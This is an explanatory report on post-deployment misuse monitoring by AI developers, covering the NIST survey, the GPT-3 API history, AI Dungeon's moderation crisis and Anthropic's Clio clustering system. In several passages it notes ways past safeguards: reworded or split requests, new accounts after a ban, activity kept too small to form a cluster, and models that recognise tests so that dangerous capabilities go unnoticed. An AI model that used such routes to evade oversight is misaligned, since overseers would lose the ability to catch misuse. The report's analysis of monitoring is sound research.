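# How AI companies monitor their products for misuse after release

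## What monitoring after release involves and why testing beforehand is not enough

Post-deployment monitoring is any measurement of an AI system, its use or its effects after release. Developers, the companies that build AI models, monitor for many reasons, from keeping a service running to learning what customers want. One reason is to detect misuse, which is any use that breaks a product's rules or harms others, even if the user intends no harm. Examples include a fraudster drafting scam messages with a chatbot and a teenager making a fake nude picture of a classmate as a joke.

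Developers also test their models before release, and these tests do find problems. *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025) describes an example from Anthropic, the company behind the chatbot Claude. While testing a tool that lets Claude operate a computer, Anthropic's staff concluded that the tool could help people produce and spread spam. Before launch, they built new ways to detect such use and an option to switch the tool off for accounts that showed signs of misuse.

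Testing before release covers only the misuse that testers thought of. By early 2026, at least 700 million people were using leading AI systems every week, according to the *International AI Safety Report*, a review of the evidence by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026). Nobody can list in advance everything that so many people will try. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) found that methods for anticipating misuse remain immature and that most organisations do not systematically list misuse scenarios. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, has acknowledged, "We cannot predict all beneficial or abusive uses of our technology."

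The technology itself also makes testing difficult. A model can give different answers to the same question, so it may pass a test once and fail it later. Connecting it to a web browser or another program can change what it can do. Models have become better at telling a test from real use, and Bengio and colleagues warn that dangerous capabilities could therefore go unnoticed before release.

### A definition and six categories

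In March 2026 the US government's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field numbered NIST AI 800-4. It defines "post-deployment" as the period after a system goes into at least partial working operation, and "monitoring" as measurement of any type, continuous or not. The survey covers the system and the components it interacts with directly, but not wider social and economic trends. That scope is rather narrow for studying misuse, since the harm often falls on people who never use the system.

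The survey draws on three online workshops, held in April and May 2025 with more than 250 participants in all, and on 87 papers. Two reviewers sorted the participants' remarks by theme, and the staff did the same with excerpts from the papers. This produced six categories, each with a guiding question. The survey is a good record of what practitioners find hard, but it does not measure how well any particular company monitors.

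| Category | Guiding question | Something a monitor might look for |
|---|---|---|
| Functionality | Does the system continue to work as intended? | Answers that get worse over time |
| Operational | Does it maintain consistent service? | Outages, or gaps in the logs |
| Human factors | Is it transparent to people and of high quality? | Flattery of users; children among the users |
| Security | Is it secure against attacks and misuse? | Attempts to write malicious software |
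| Compliance | Does it adhere to laws and directives? | Breaches of the terms of service |
| Large-scale impacts | Does it promote human flourishing? | Harm spread thinly over thousands of people |

Misuse falls mainly under security, but it also falls under other categories. A chatbot that agrees too readily with a user in distress is a matter of human factors, and some harms show only at large scale, when no single conversation looks alarming. Rao and colleagues put breaches of the terms of service under compliance, and they acknowledge that the six categories overlap. Security took up a larger share of the papers than of the workshop remarks, while the reverse was true of human factors. The NIST staff read this as a possible sign that researchers have neglected human factors.

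### The cycle from signal to change

Monitoring for misuse tends to run in a cycle. It starts with a signal, which is evidence that a product is causing trouble. An automated system may then flag a conversation or account, marking it for further checking. In human review, trained staff read the flagged material and decide what to do. The developer then takes an enforcement action, which may be a warning, a block, a suspension, a ban or a report to somebody else, such as the police. If the case has exposed a gap, the developer may also change the product or the usage policy, its published rules on what the product is for. Users adapt to the change, some by looking for a way round it, and their behaviour produces new signals.

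Most flags come from classifiers, models that score a message, image or account for signs of a given kind of misuse. Anthropic uses versions of Claude for this and runs several at once, each to detect one type of harm. They have to process trillions of tokens (the word fragments a model reads and writes) without using too much computing power or disrupting harmless use. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) describes how developers commonly arrange such systems in layers. Fast classifiers screen messages as they pass, slower and more thorough ones re-examine what those flag, and periodic reviews of the pooled logs look for misuse that the real-time screening missed.

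Some enforcement happens before a person reviews the conversation. If a classifier suspects that a user is trying to make spam or malware, Anthropic can add instructions to Claude mid-conversation to steer its reply or, in a narrow set of cases, stop the reply. The website ConductAtlas objects in *Safeguards Team Monitoring and Enforcement* that the company can alter outputs this way without telling the user. OpenAI takes similar measures in ChatGPT. It typically warns the user or blocks the reply, may prevent the user from sharing the chat, and bans accounts only for egregious behaviour, according to its *How we identify problematic content on our services for individuals*. Users can appeal, and OpenAI says in *Trasparenza e moderazione dei contenuti*, its page on transparency and content moderation, that it will reverse an action if the appeal succeeds.

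Human review is the bottleneck in the monitoring cycle because reviewers cannot keep pace with traffic as classifiers can. Misuse is rare, so even an accurate classifier can flag more harmless users than harmful ones. A developer that makes its classifiers more sensitive catches more misuse but also creates more alerts than its reviewers can handle. Sidhu and colleagues list this trade-off among the unsolved problems.

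The last step, change, can involve altering the model itself. At Anthropic, staff who find a pattern of harmful answers can work with the training teams to adjust how training rewards the model, or rewrite the standing instructions that a released model receives. The company used a simpler remedy during the 2024 US election. It worked with an outside group, the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, to study when Claude might give outdated voting information, then added a banner that sent users to a reliable source.

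### Where signals come from and who has a stake

A classifier that reads one message at a time misses misuse spread across several. Aleah Houze, OpenAI's head of product policy, described this problem to reporters in August 2026 (Axios, *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs*, 2026). Someone might ask about a weakness in a company's software in one conversation, then about remote access or what security tools can detect in a later one. An honest engineer could ask either question, but together they may point to an attack. Developers therefore also look for patterns across whole accounts, partly by analysing machine-written summaries of conversations.

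Many signs of misuse come from people. Users report chats and images. Staff notice problems, and some companies, including Anthropic and xAI, let employees raise safety concerns anonymously. Outside researchers report flaws, sometimes for a reward. Journalists publish cases that the developer missed, and police ask about suspects. Anthropic also watches social media and hacker forums for talk of abuse. Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of generative AI cloud services in which people, not automated monitors, reported 38.3% of production incidents. The study covered operational incidents, so the figure applies only loosely to misuse, but it is a reason not to rely on classifiers alone.

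Reports from people are also biased. One workshop participant told Rao and colleagues that people ignore pop-up surveys unless they are unhappy, and another complained that incident monitoring depends too much on what the news covers.

A product's stakeholders, the people with an interest in how it is used, include more than its users. *Safe beyond sale* (Stein and Dunlop, 2024) traces a chain from the hosts who make a model available, through the companies that build applications on it and the users of those applications, to "affected people". One example of an affected person is a job applicant whom a recruiter's AI tool rejects because of their name. Staff, outside experts and regulators also have a stake. Affected people are in the weakest position because they may never have used the product, so they have no chat to report and may not know that AI was involved.

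### Usage limits

A usage limit is a boundary on who may use a product or for what. Developers combine several kinds, since each leaves something open.

| Limit | What it can stop | What can get past it |
|---|---|---|
| Policy text | Misuse by people who would follow a rule if they knew it | Anyone who ignores the rule |
| Contract | Uses that would cost a business customer its access | Uses that the developer has no means of checking |
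| Age check | Use by children, or use of adult features by them | A child on an adult's account |
| Rate limit (a cap on requests in a given time) | Bulk work such as mass spam | A single harmful request; many accounts that each stay under the cap |
| Model refusal | A harmful answer, before the user sees it | A reworded request, or one split into innocent-looking parts |
| Account ban | Further use by a known offender | A new account, or another company's model |

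Written policies prevent little misuse by themselves, but the other limits depend on them. OpenAI's *Usage Policies* say that people who break the rules may lose access, which gives the company grounds to ban them later. A stricter option is to restrict a model to chosen customers, as Anthropic did in June 2026 when it offered Claude Mythos 5 only to approved partners.

### What a developer cannot see

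Every step of the cycle depends on somebody seeing how the model is used, and for some models the developer can't see this. The developer of an open-weight model publishes its weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, so anyone can download and run it. If a cloud company runs the model for its customers, that company at least processes the usage data. If people run it on their own machines, collecting usage data at any scale is very difficult. The developer also can't withdraw the model after release. A participant in the NIST workshops called open-weight models "harder to monitor and impossible to retract".

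Use by business customers is also hard to monitor. Many of them build a model into their own products through an API, the interface by which their software sends the model requests. These companies are called deployers, and the developer does not know who their users are. Anthropic's *API Safeguards Tools* lets deployers choose whether to pass on an ID for each user, so thousands of people may appear to the developer as one account. Some customers also have zero data retention agreements, under which the developer does not store inputs or outputs except to meet legal duties or combat misuse. Anthropic still keeps its classifiers' results under these agreements, but without the conversations, reviewers have little to check a result against.

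In 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI disagreed openly over retaining customers' data to detect misuse. From 9 June Anthropic required business customers of its most capable models to accept 30 days of data retention; it already stored consumers' chats. It argued that sophisticated attacks span many requests, and admitted that the rule would be unpopular and might lose it business. In August OpenAI announced that it was testing a system to detect such attacks without access to the data. According to Axios, the system would send OpenAI a narrowly defined safety signal and keep the prompts and replies hidden.

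Anthropic then made a partial concession to its customers. *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* describes a plan under which businesses can store the data in their own cloud accounts. Anthropic's automated systems analyse the data there, but the flags go to the customer's staff, so the customer does the human review instead of Anthropic. This should work well against a thief who has stolen an employee's password, but less well when the customer's own managers are behind the misuse.

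Much of the harm also happens outside the chat, such as when a scam message reaches its victim by phone or a faked picture spreads through a school. Even if the developer has a record of the conversation that produced the message or picture, it may not know what the user intended or whether anyone was harmed.

### Obstacles, and the case for governments

Rao and colleagues found obstacles that apply to every kind of monitoring, and weak incentives are among the most basic. Monitoring takes money and skilled staff, and participants said customers have to want it before anyone will build it. Reporting an incident can also embarrass the company that does it, and mostly benefits others.

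Information about incidents is therefore not shared well. No central body receives reports, the public databases each use their own criteria, and participants were unsure where to report a model's bad behaviour, as opposed to an ordinary security flaw. Outsiders have pressed for more openness. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), which assesses what developers disclose, has seven indicators on post-deployment monitoring, on topics such as protocols for reporting misuse and rewards for finding flaws. These indicators mostly concern channels and procedures, so a company could score well on them without disclosing how often its classifiers are wrong.

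Monitoring methods are also unsettled. "It's often unclear what exactly to monitor and how," one participant said. Others worried about the streetlight effect, the tendency to search where data are plentiful instead of where the problem is likely to be. This is a danger in monitoring for misuse because companies have plenty of chat logs but little evidence about victims.

Stein, Bernardi and Dunlop (2024), in *The Role of Governments in Increasing Interconnected Post-Deployment Monitoring of AI*, argue that information from before release cannot be enough because risk arises from real use, and that governments should help monitor AI after release. Three kinds of information matter at that stage: which businesses have built a model into their products, how people use those products, and what incidents and wider effects follow. Different parties hold each kind. Companies have little reason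 to share theirs, and researchers and campaigners lack access. Governments can compel disclosure and combine the information. For instance, usage data might show that many employers screen job applicants with the same few AI systems. Combined with evidence that such systems treat some names unfairly, this data would reveal a risk of discrimination across a whole labour market, which neither source shows alone.

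They recommend giving priority to incident reporting that traces harm back to the use of AI, setting up voluntary or compulsory channels for gathering information, requesting specific figures and hiring people to analyse them, and supporting technical aids such as watermarks and identifiers for AI agents. The European Union and California now require reports of certain serious incidents, which partly meets these recommendations.

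Other industries offer encouraging but mixed precedents. The US Food and Drug Administration monitors medicines after sale and can add warnings or withdraw a drug. Investigations by transport safety boards have sharply cut deaths, but only in high-income countries. Privacy is the most serious objection in principle to monitoring, and Stein and Dunlop accept that government scanning of people's chats would limit political freedom. Stein and colleagues would rely mainly on aggregate statistics and would use chat logs only with users' consent and with names removed.

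For misuse, the harder problem may be interpreting the statistics. If a company's bans double in a year, misuse may have doubled, or the company may have started to look for it properly. Governments could ask companies to report how many requests they refuse and how many accounts they close, but Stein and colleagues note that having to report these figures could give companies a reason to detect less.

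## The GPT-3 API, 2020 to 2022: from approving each application to watching use

GPT-3 was the first large language model sold as a service, so OpenAI had no earlier example to follow in deciding what customers could do with it. In June 2020 the company opened a private beta of an API through which approved businesses and researchers could send GPT-3 some text and receive a continuation. The model stayed on OpenAI's servers. With GPT-2, the previous model, OpenAI had worried about uses such as disinformation, which are hard to prevent once anyone can download a model. OpenAI said in its launch announcement that an API would let it respond to misuse more easily, bring in money for research, and let smaller firms use a model they could not afford to run.

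*Structured access* (2022), a chapter on ways of releasing AI, treats this arrangement as an early example of a new approach that lets people use a tool without learning enough about it to build an altered copy. *Understanding the Capabilities, Limitations, and Societal Impact of Large Language Models* (2021) reports that participants in a workshop on GPT-3 agreed that the API made use easier to constrain, and that they also asked who would get access and why.

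### Approval before launch

At first, OpenAI approved applications one at a time. A developer joined a waiting list for access, built a product, and then needed permission to launch it. Reviewers asked whether OpenAI supported that kind of use, how open-ended and risky the application was, how the developer planned to handle misuse, and who the end users would be.

OpenAI gave a lot of weight to how open-ended a program was. It considered a program that turns any prompt into large amounts of text especially easy to misuse. A developer could reduce the risk by restricting the topics, filtering the output, capping its length or having a person check it.

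OpenAI's review form required applicants to state the longest input and output they would allow, describe their safeguards, and supply a short video of each feature that included at least one irrelevant or inappropriate input. OpenAI typically replied within two business days with an approval, a refusal or further questions. *What it takes to build a product with OpenAI GPT-3*, a developer's guide from the period, advised readers to limit themselves to five users until they were approved, and warned that each new feature of an approved product needed its own review. In the OpenAI forum thread *Successful Pre-launch Review Request examples?*, a developer, jkane, asked whether safety was the main test, and an employee confirmed that it was. The employee added that OpenAI tried to give refused applicants feedback so that they could amend their products.

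OpenAI prohibited some uses for all developers and allowed others only under tight conditions. The developer's guide lists several of these rules, and developers quoted others in forum threads such as *Content Completer requirements library*, *Confused with the use case guideline* and *Understanding the Guidelines for Chatbots*.

| Use | OpenAI's limit, around 2021 |
|---|---|
| Writing on a topic of the user's choice | About two sentences (30 tokens) |
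| Summarising | Sometimes approved, for a paragraph of input (150 tokens) and with OpenAI's content filter |
| Chatbots | Only for a clear business or user purpose; no "non-platonic" replies |
| Social media | No tweet or Instagram generators; no automatic posting |
| Medical advice, legal advice, political text | Not allowed |

Developers complained that OpenAI applied the rules unevenly. One pointed to an established company whose product wrote whole paragraphs, far more than 30 tokens, and asked whether OpenAI was creating monopolies for early companies. OpenAI staff replied that some products had older approvals and that the company worked with selected partners to develop its guidelines. This may have been a sensible way to learn, but it gave newcomers little idea of what they could build.

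OpenAI's concerns about chatbots included false medical information, racist language and encouragement of self-harm. A developer who had lost permission halfway through a project objected to the chatbot rules, arguing that a character in a game posed few of these dangers. The developer suspected that OpenAI mainly feared bad publicity. Another developer had tried a chatbot without content filters and found that it repeatedly defended the use of racist words.

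OpenAI could also withdraw access after launch. In September 2021 it cut off Project December, a chatbot service by the programmer Jason Rohrer. According to NDTV (2021), OpenAI had told Rohrer to dilute the project or close it, and Rohrer had refused to add an automated monitoring tool.

### AI Dungeon

The hardest case of these years was AI Dungeon, a text game in which the player types an action and a language model writes what happens next. OpenAI had promoted its developer, Latitude, a small company in Utah. Latitude launched the game in December 2019 on the freely available GPT-2 and moved it to GPT-3 in July 2020. The game was about as open-ended as an application could be. Wired's *It Began as an AI-Fueled Dungeon Game. It Got Much Darker* (2021) reported that OpenAI nonetheless exempted Latitude from the filters against profanity, hate speech and sexual content that it required most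 customers to use.

Within days of the launch, players told Latitude about sexual content that made them uncomfortable, and in the first months some posted that the game sometimes wrote children into sexual scenes. Latitude added an optional "safe mode" and banned players it caught generating sexual content about children, but it did not want to police private stories in general. Its chief executive, Nick Walton, said in *Latitude Games AI Dungeon was changing the face of AI-generated content* (Utah Business, February 2021) that the aim was to help players avoid content they disliked.

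In April 2021 a new monitoring system at OpenAI detected that some players were prompting AI Dungeon to produce stories of sexual encounters involving children. OpenAI told Latitude to act at once. Latitude gives a different account in AI Dungeon's *OpenAI and Filters*, saying that it noticed such stories among those players had published and approached OpenAI itself. Either way, players had first raised the problem in public more than a year earlier.

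OpenAI let Latitude choose between writing its own filter very quickly and adopting OpenAI's, which also blocked sex between adults and fantasy violence. Latitude depended on OpenAI's models and believed it might lose access to them. It wrote its own filter and activated it on 26 April without telling players, who began to see the message "The AI doesn't know what to say" in the middle of their stories. The next day, Latitude explained that it was testing a system to prevent sexual content involving minors.

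The filter made obvious mistakes, such as reacting to a mention of an "8-year-old laptop". In Vice's *Text Adventure Game Community In Chaos Over Moderators Reading Their Erotica*, one player said that a character who was a mother could no longer hug her children goodbye. Other players posted screenshots of material the filter should have caught but missed. Techdirt's *Content Moderation Case Study* describes the first version as a blocklist, which would explain both kinds of error, since a blocklist matches words without regard to what a sentence means. Screenshots from angry players can't establish an error rate, but Latitude later conceded that false positives had made it difficult to write stories, even for players who understood the policy.

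Some players also lost their accounts by mistake, because the first version banned people automatically and the game had written some of the offending text. Latitude had further trained its model on a collection of stories, which players discovered contained unsafe material. Latitude removed the material and trained a new model, then concluded that OpenAI's underlying model had also learned from unsafe text. Banning a player for text the model wrote is a poor remedy, since the player may have done nothing wrong and the model will write the same thing for somebody else.

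Human review, the usual check on a crude filter, caused even more anger. Latitude said its staff would stop reading a story if the flag proved wrong, but might look through the player's other stories if it proved right. Many of the stories were erotica about adults, which Latitude allowed, and the players had assumed nobody else would see them. For one player, who used the game to deal with memories of being sexually abused as a child, the new policy was like "suddenly revealing there was a hidden camera in the bedroom all along".

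Two leaks made the fear of exposure more reasonable. In April somebody used a security flaw to download several hundred thousand stories, and found words suggesting explicit sex in 31% of a sample of 188,000. The figure shows how much private and permitted sexual writing careless flagging could put in front of a reviewer, though it doesn't measure how many stories involved children.

The second leak came from OpenAI's effort to detect abuse. On 27 May Latitude learned that about 100 extracts from players' stories had appeared on 4chan, an anonymous message board. OpenAI traced them to a contractor whose job was to label examples of sexual text about children. According to AI Dungeon's *Taskup Data Incident*, OpenAI had passed on the stories without Latitude's knowledge or permission. Latitude was slow to tell its players, partly because OpenAI had to approve Latitude's public statements.

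The three parties wanted different limits. OpenAI wanted its model to produce no sexual content about children, but the filters it offered blocked much more. Latitude accepted that ban but wanted to keep sex between adults, violence and swearing, which its customers paid for. Many players also accepted the ban but objected to having their private fiction scanned and read. Some feared that the list of forbidden subjects would grow. OpenAI had the most power because it could switch off the model, but players could leave. The game's rating in Google's app store fell from a high of 4.8 to 2.6 within weeks. Thousands joined the online community of NovelAI, a planned rival that used an openly available model beyond OpenAI's control.

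Latitude and OpenAI reached an agreement in August 2021. When a player's input triggered OpenAI's filter, the game would send it to a model that Latitude ran itself instead of blocking it. The player could continue under Latitude's looser rules, but with slower replies. Latitude also stopped having staff read private stories that month, and it later changed its main AI supplier.

Latitude has since narrowed its controls to roughly what players had asked for. In AI Dungeon's *How does content moderation work?*, it promises never to moderate unpublished single-player stories or have people read them. It still blocks the model from writing content that promotes or glorifies the sexual exploitation of children, but it does not penalize players whose stories trigger the block. Under this policy, Latitude will not learn which players repeatedly try to generate such content.

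OpenAI banned erotic uses of its models altogether. When OpenAI (2021) published its new content rules in November, it said its system could not reliably tell harmful adult content from acceptable use. The company's head of product safety at the time later gave another reason in DT Next's *Moral hazard*, a reprinted newspaper essay. Staff had worried about how intensely some users became attached to chatbots, and about the effect of volatile sexual exchanges on people with mental health problems.

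### What OpenAI had expected and what it found

OpenAI's *Lessons learned on language model safety and misuse* (2022) describes the company's first two years of running the API. Before launch, its staff had focused on influence operations, which are covert campaigns to sway public opinion. They also expected people to generate misleading political content with GPT-3 and malware with Codex, a related model that writes code. OpenAI designed its rules and detection around these risks.

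By March 2022, OpenAI had stopped hundreds of actors who were trying to misuse GPT-3 for a wide range of purposes, including spam promoting dubious medical products and role-play of racist fantasies. OpenAI had not anticipated some of this misuse, and had anticipated other kinds but not expected them to be so common.

OpenAI had capped the length of outputs because earlier influence operations had used long misleading articles written by hand. Developers particularly disliked this rule, and when OpenAI ran a pilot study of longer texts, it found that the caps had little effect on policy violations. Without the pilot, it might have kept the caps. Its staff came to think that short posts that boost misleading content might be the greater danger.

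OpenAI also built classifiers for erotic content, hate speech, violence, harassment and self-harm, partly because existing academic tests did not reflect the misuse it saw in practice. It used the same classifiers to remove such material from the text used to train later models. The company admitted that it had filtered GPT-3's training data less aggressively than it might have because it had thought of the model as an internal research project. It had also been slow to deal with some misuse where it had no clear policy.

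This is useful evidence that prediction alone was a poor guide to misuse, but weaker evidence about which kinds of misuse were most common. OpenAI could count only what it detected, and it did not break down the "hundreds of actors" by type or give an error rate for its classifiers. Spam is repetitive and fairly easy to spot, while a competent propagandist might request a few harmless-looking paragraphs. The review process may also have kept some propagandists away. OpenAI wrote that it was exploring ways to share statistics on safety incidents, which would have helped to show which kinds of misuse were most common.

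### The end of application review

OpenAI ended the approval system in stages. In November 2021 it removed the waiting list, published a list of forbidden content and offered developers a free content filter, but it still reviewed applications before launch. On 25 October 2022 it told developers that they no longer had to wait for approval if they followed its policies, according to OpenAI's record of policy changes. Two weeks later it stopped requiring them to register their applications and said that it would use automated and manual methods to look for violations.

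OpenAI stopped requiring developers to register their applications because it believed that monitoring would prevent misuse more effectively and cause developers less trouble at the start, according to an explanation that a developer copied into the forum thread *We no longer require you to register your applications with OpenAI*. A spokesperson later said that OpenAI had approved the overwhelming majority of the applications it vetted. That could mean that the review caught little, or that it deterred bad applicants and led others to add safeguards before they applied.

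The argument for moving from approving applications to monitoring use is still strong. A reviewer sees a description and a short video, whereas the trouble at AI Dungeon came from what the model and thousands of players did afterwards. But monitoring usually finds a harmful product only once people are using it, and somebody may have to read what they wrote.

By March 2023 OpenAI had combined its separate rules on applications and content into one usage policy. It enforced the policy with classifiers, warnings, suspensions and bans, according to the *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023). Reviewers checked whether the classifiers were blocking the right things, and staff investigated unusual API traffic to learn about new kinds of abuse.

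By 2026 the system also accepted user reports and appeals, according to OpenAI's *Transparency & content moderation* (2026). OpenAI still required advance approval for a few uses, mainly national security, law enforcement and services that give others direct access to its models.

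## Clio: finding patterns of use without reading conversations

AI Dungeon's players were angry that staff could read their stories. A large chatbot company faces the same problem on a far greater scale, since it receives millions of messages a day, many of them private. Classifiers let staff avoid reading most of these messages, but each one detects only the kind of misuse it was built to detect.

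In December 2024 Anthropic announced Clio (short for "Claude insights and observations"), a system meant to fill this gap. It uses Claude to summarise large numbers of conversations and group them by topic. Analysts then see descriptions of the groups instead of the conversations. Anthropic's announcement, *Clio* (2024), compares the system to Google Trends, which shows what people search for without showing who searched. By August 2026 the company had renamed it Anthropic Insights.

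### From one conversation to a map of topics

The accompanying research paper, *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024), describes the method in enough detail for others to rebuild most of it. An invented example shows how it works. Marta owns a bakery called Marta's Oven in the Welsh town of Brecon. She asks Claude to write an email demanding a refund from a supplier that delivered damp flour.

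Clio first extracts attributes from each conversation, which Anthropic calls facets. Ordinary code counts some of them, such as the number of messages. A small, cheap model works out others by answering a set question, such as what the user wants the assistant to do. For Marta's conversation, the answers might be "English", "four messages" and "to draft a complaint to a supplier about a faulty delivery".

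Clio then converts that last answer into an embedding, a list of 768 numbers that serve as coordinates. A model trained on text assigns the numbers so that sentences with similar meanings are close together. Marta's request would be close to "to ask a wholesaler to replace broken crockery", although the two share few words.

Clio then groups nearby conversations into clusters with a standard algorithm called k-means. An analyst chooses the number of clusters, k, which can be many thousands. The algorithm places k centre points among the conversations and assigns each conversation to the nearest centre. It then moves each centre to the average position of its conversations, and repeats the last two steps until the groups stop changing.

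A larger Claude model reads 50 summaries drawn at random from each cluster and 50 from just outside it, so that it can tell what sets the cluster apart. It then writes a two-sentence description and a name of at most ten words. Marta's cluster might be named "Draft complaints to suppliers about faulty goods".

Thousands of clusters are too many to browse, so Claude arranges them in a hierarchy. It proposes broader headings for batches of about 40 similar clusters, merges duplicate headings, and assigns each cluster to the one that fits best. Marta's cluster might go under "Write business correspondence", and that under "Help with business operations". An analyst can explore the hierarchy as a tree or a map, in which Marta's conversation only adds one to a count. The analyst can colour either view by language, growth or the share of requests that Claude refused.

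Anthropic estimated that running Clio on 100,000 conversations costs $48.81. About $45 of that is for the first step, in which a model reads every conversation.

### Four layers of privacy

Anthropic relies on four layers of protection to keep people like Marta unidentifiable:

1. The instructions for summarising a conversation tell Claude to omit names, places, contact details and all other proper nouns. "Marta's Oven" and "Brecon" should disappear here.
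2. Clio discards any cluster with too few conversations or too few separate accounts.
3. The model that describes a cluster receives another instruction to leave out private information.
4. A model grades each description for privacy from 1 to 5, and Clio removes those that score below 3. A score of 3 means that the details might narrow the possibilities to a few thousand people.

If the first model mistakenly left in the bakery's name, an analyst would see the name only if the describing model repeated it and the auditing model missed it.

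Anthropic counts information as private only if it identifies an individual or a small group, such as a village of 100 people or a business of 15, however sensitive the subject is. For example, the auditing model's instructions assign the top score to a description of a user's severe suicidal thoughts, as long as it doesn't identify the user.

Tamkin and colleagues measured how well these layers work instead of offering a mathematical guarantee because, they explain, such guarantees are hard to apply to rich written descriptions. Nobody can prove that a language model will always obey an instruction to omit names.

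In the main test, the auditing model graded a sample of 5,000 conversations at successive stages of Clio's processing. About 10% of the raw conversations scored 1 or 2, meaning they contained private information. The share fell to about 1.5% after Claude summarised them. No cluster description scored 3 or below, so the final audit would have had nothing to remove.

This is encouraging, but it is weak evidence about millions of conversations. If clusters held about 100 conversations each, as Anthropic's cost estimate assumes, the sample produced only about 50 descriptions. The auditor was also a Claude model, so it could miss the same private details as the Claude models whose work it graded. It judged 98% of 1,237 test examples correctly, but Anthropic had made the examples with private information by inserting fictional details into harmless descriptions, and these may be easier to spot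 than an accidental leak.

### Tests of accuracy

To test whether Clio's groups match what people discuss, Anthropic ran it on chats with known topics. Staff chose 20 broad topics, such as financial planning, and had Claude invent narrower subjects and then write chats about them in 15 languages. Clio summarised and clustered the 19,476 chats and assigned each cluster to one of the 20 topics. Its assignments were 94% accurate, compared with 5% for random guessing, and accuracy was above 92% in every language.

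Accuracy fell to 84% on a second set of 19,488 chats about harmful subjects. Tamkin and colleagues attribute this partly to overlapping categories and partly to Claude's evasiveness about such material, which affected both the test chats and their analysis. Clio is therefore probably less accurate on the conversations that matter most for detecting misuse.

Both figures may overstate how well the system performs, because Claude both wrote and sorted the chats, and Clio had the list of correct topics in advance. When Clio had to create its own headings, most were sensible, but it put many questions about geopolitics under a heading that also covered technical troubleshooting.

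Staff also checked Claude's summaries of 200 real conversations by hand and judged 96% of them accurate. Anthropic's systems had flagged half of the conversations as potentially harmful. Most errors came from long conversations on several topics, where Claude tended to include the more harmful request and leave out others. This helps when searching for misuse but would distort a survey of ordinary use.

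### Finding misuse

For safety work, Anthropic turns off the minimum cluster size and the final audit because it wants to find and act against particular accounts. According to Anthropic's *How does Clio analyze usage patterns while protecting user data?*, this is a different version of Clio, and its results can be linked to individual accounts. Only a small number of authorised staff may see these results. If a cluster looks suspicious, they can read its conversations and decide on an enforcement action. Staff could therefore trace Marta's email to her account in a safety run, but analysts doing a research run would see only the cluster.

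Anthropic's published research results cover only the free and Pro versions of Claude and leave out all business customers. Its safety runs also include some traffic from customers who use its API directly, but they exclude certain accounts, such as trusted organisations with zero data retention agreements.

Clio's clearest success was against a spam network. In late September 2024, it produced a large cluster in which many accounts asked Claude for search-engine keywords on the same topic. Choosing keywords is ordinary marketing, and none of the conversations broke the usage policy on its own. Staff investigated the accounts, concluded that they formed an automated network producing spam to manipulate search results, and removed them.

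Two other clusters led to bans. In one, many accounts used an identical, complicated prompt to start sexual role-play with Claude. Anthropic banned the accounts because they were coordinated, and noted that it does not usually ban an account for a single violation involving sexual content. In the other, staff found that several accounts with heavy traffic were reselling access to Claude. Because Clio groups conversations by meaning, it found some abuse that a search for matching text would have missed. These cases show that the method can work, but not how often, because Anthropic did not publish how many accounts it banned or how many suspicious clusters proved innocent.

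Clio also helps when Anthropic does not know what problems to expect. In October 2024, the company released a tool that lets Claude operate a computer. Staff then ran Clio on a large sample of conversations that used the tool, to look for problems their tests had missed. They refined their safeguards and acted against some accounts, but Anthropic gave no details of what they found.

Before the 2024 US elections, Claude picked out conversations that had anything to do with American politics or voting, and Clio then clustered them. Many clusters were harmless, such as explanations of the political system. Staff examined others more closely and removed some accounts, mostly for general campaigning, such as writing campaign material, which Anthropic's policy prohibited.

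Anthropic repeated the exercise before the 2026 midterms with 250,000 conversations from a single week. *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) reports that about 0.51% of US conversations concerned elections or voting, 0.01% asked Claude whom or what to vote for, and 0.002% broke the election rules. The last figure, one in 50,000, represents at most about five conversations in the sample, so such misuse appears to have been rare, but the rate is only a rough estimate.

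Anthropic also used Clio to check its classifiers. Claude rated 500,000 conversations from 1 to 5 by how concerning they were. Staff then compared each cluster's average score with the share of its conversations that the classifiers had flagged. The correlation was 0.71, where 1 would be perfect agreement and 0 no relationship. Clusters where the two methods disagreed pointed to likely mistakes.

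| Likely error | Kind of conversation |
|---|---|
| False positive | Job seekers asking for help with CVs, perhaps because the personal details resembled an attempt to track somebody |
| False positive | Programming questions about security or networks |
| False positive | Combat statistics for Dungeons & Dragons |
| False negative | Translations of sexually explicit text |
| False negative | Requests for an "uncensored" novel with extreme sex and violence (classifiers flagged 60%) |
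| False negative | Unrestricted role-play on sensitive themes (classifiers flagged 31%) |

This comparison treats Claude's scores as correct, but they can be wrong. Across the 200 conversations that staff checked by hand, the scores had a rank correlation of 0.84 with those of human reviewers. Staff can use disagreements between the scores and the flags to decide where to look, but they still have to read some conversations to find out which method is wrong. A missing flag also doesn't mean that the user received a harmful answer, since Claude may have refused.

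### Objections and replies

A system that can find everyone who discusses a subject could also be used for surveillance. Anthropic consulted experts on privacy and civil liberties while developing Clio, and their concerns included government access to the data. Tamkin and colleagues reply that Anthropic restricts who can use Clio, stores as little data as possible and limits how long it keeps it. They add that clustering and summarising text were already common techniques, so the question is whether this use is justified. They think the privacy protections and the benefit to society justify it, and they argue that publishing the method is better than using it in secret.

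Most of these protections are policies that Anthropic can change. For example, in 2024 Tamkin and colleagues listed Clio's lack of support for analysis by geography as a safeguard. Anthropic's 2026 election study included figures specific to the United States, so the company has evidently relaxed that limit, at least for whole countries.

Another danger is that Clio places an innocent user's conversation in a suspicious cluster. Anthropic said in 2024 that it took no automated action based on clusters alone. This protects such users from an automatic ban, but an employee may still read their conversations.

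Tamkin and colleagues largely concede that Clio is of little use for detecting rare harms, such as a single case of extreme misuse, because it looks for patterns across many conversations. Attackers could also try to keep their activity too small to form a cluster. Anthropic keeps its exact values of k secret because they would reveal how much coordinated activity could escape notice. A Clio run that finds no misuse does not prove that there was none, so Anthropic uses the system alongside classifiers and other methods.

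### Adding a formal guarantee

Researchers now study whether Clio's summaries can leak private information. *Urania* (Liu, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) presents a Google system that does a similar job with differential privacy, a mathematical limit on how much any one record can affect what a system publishes.

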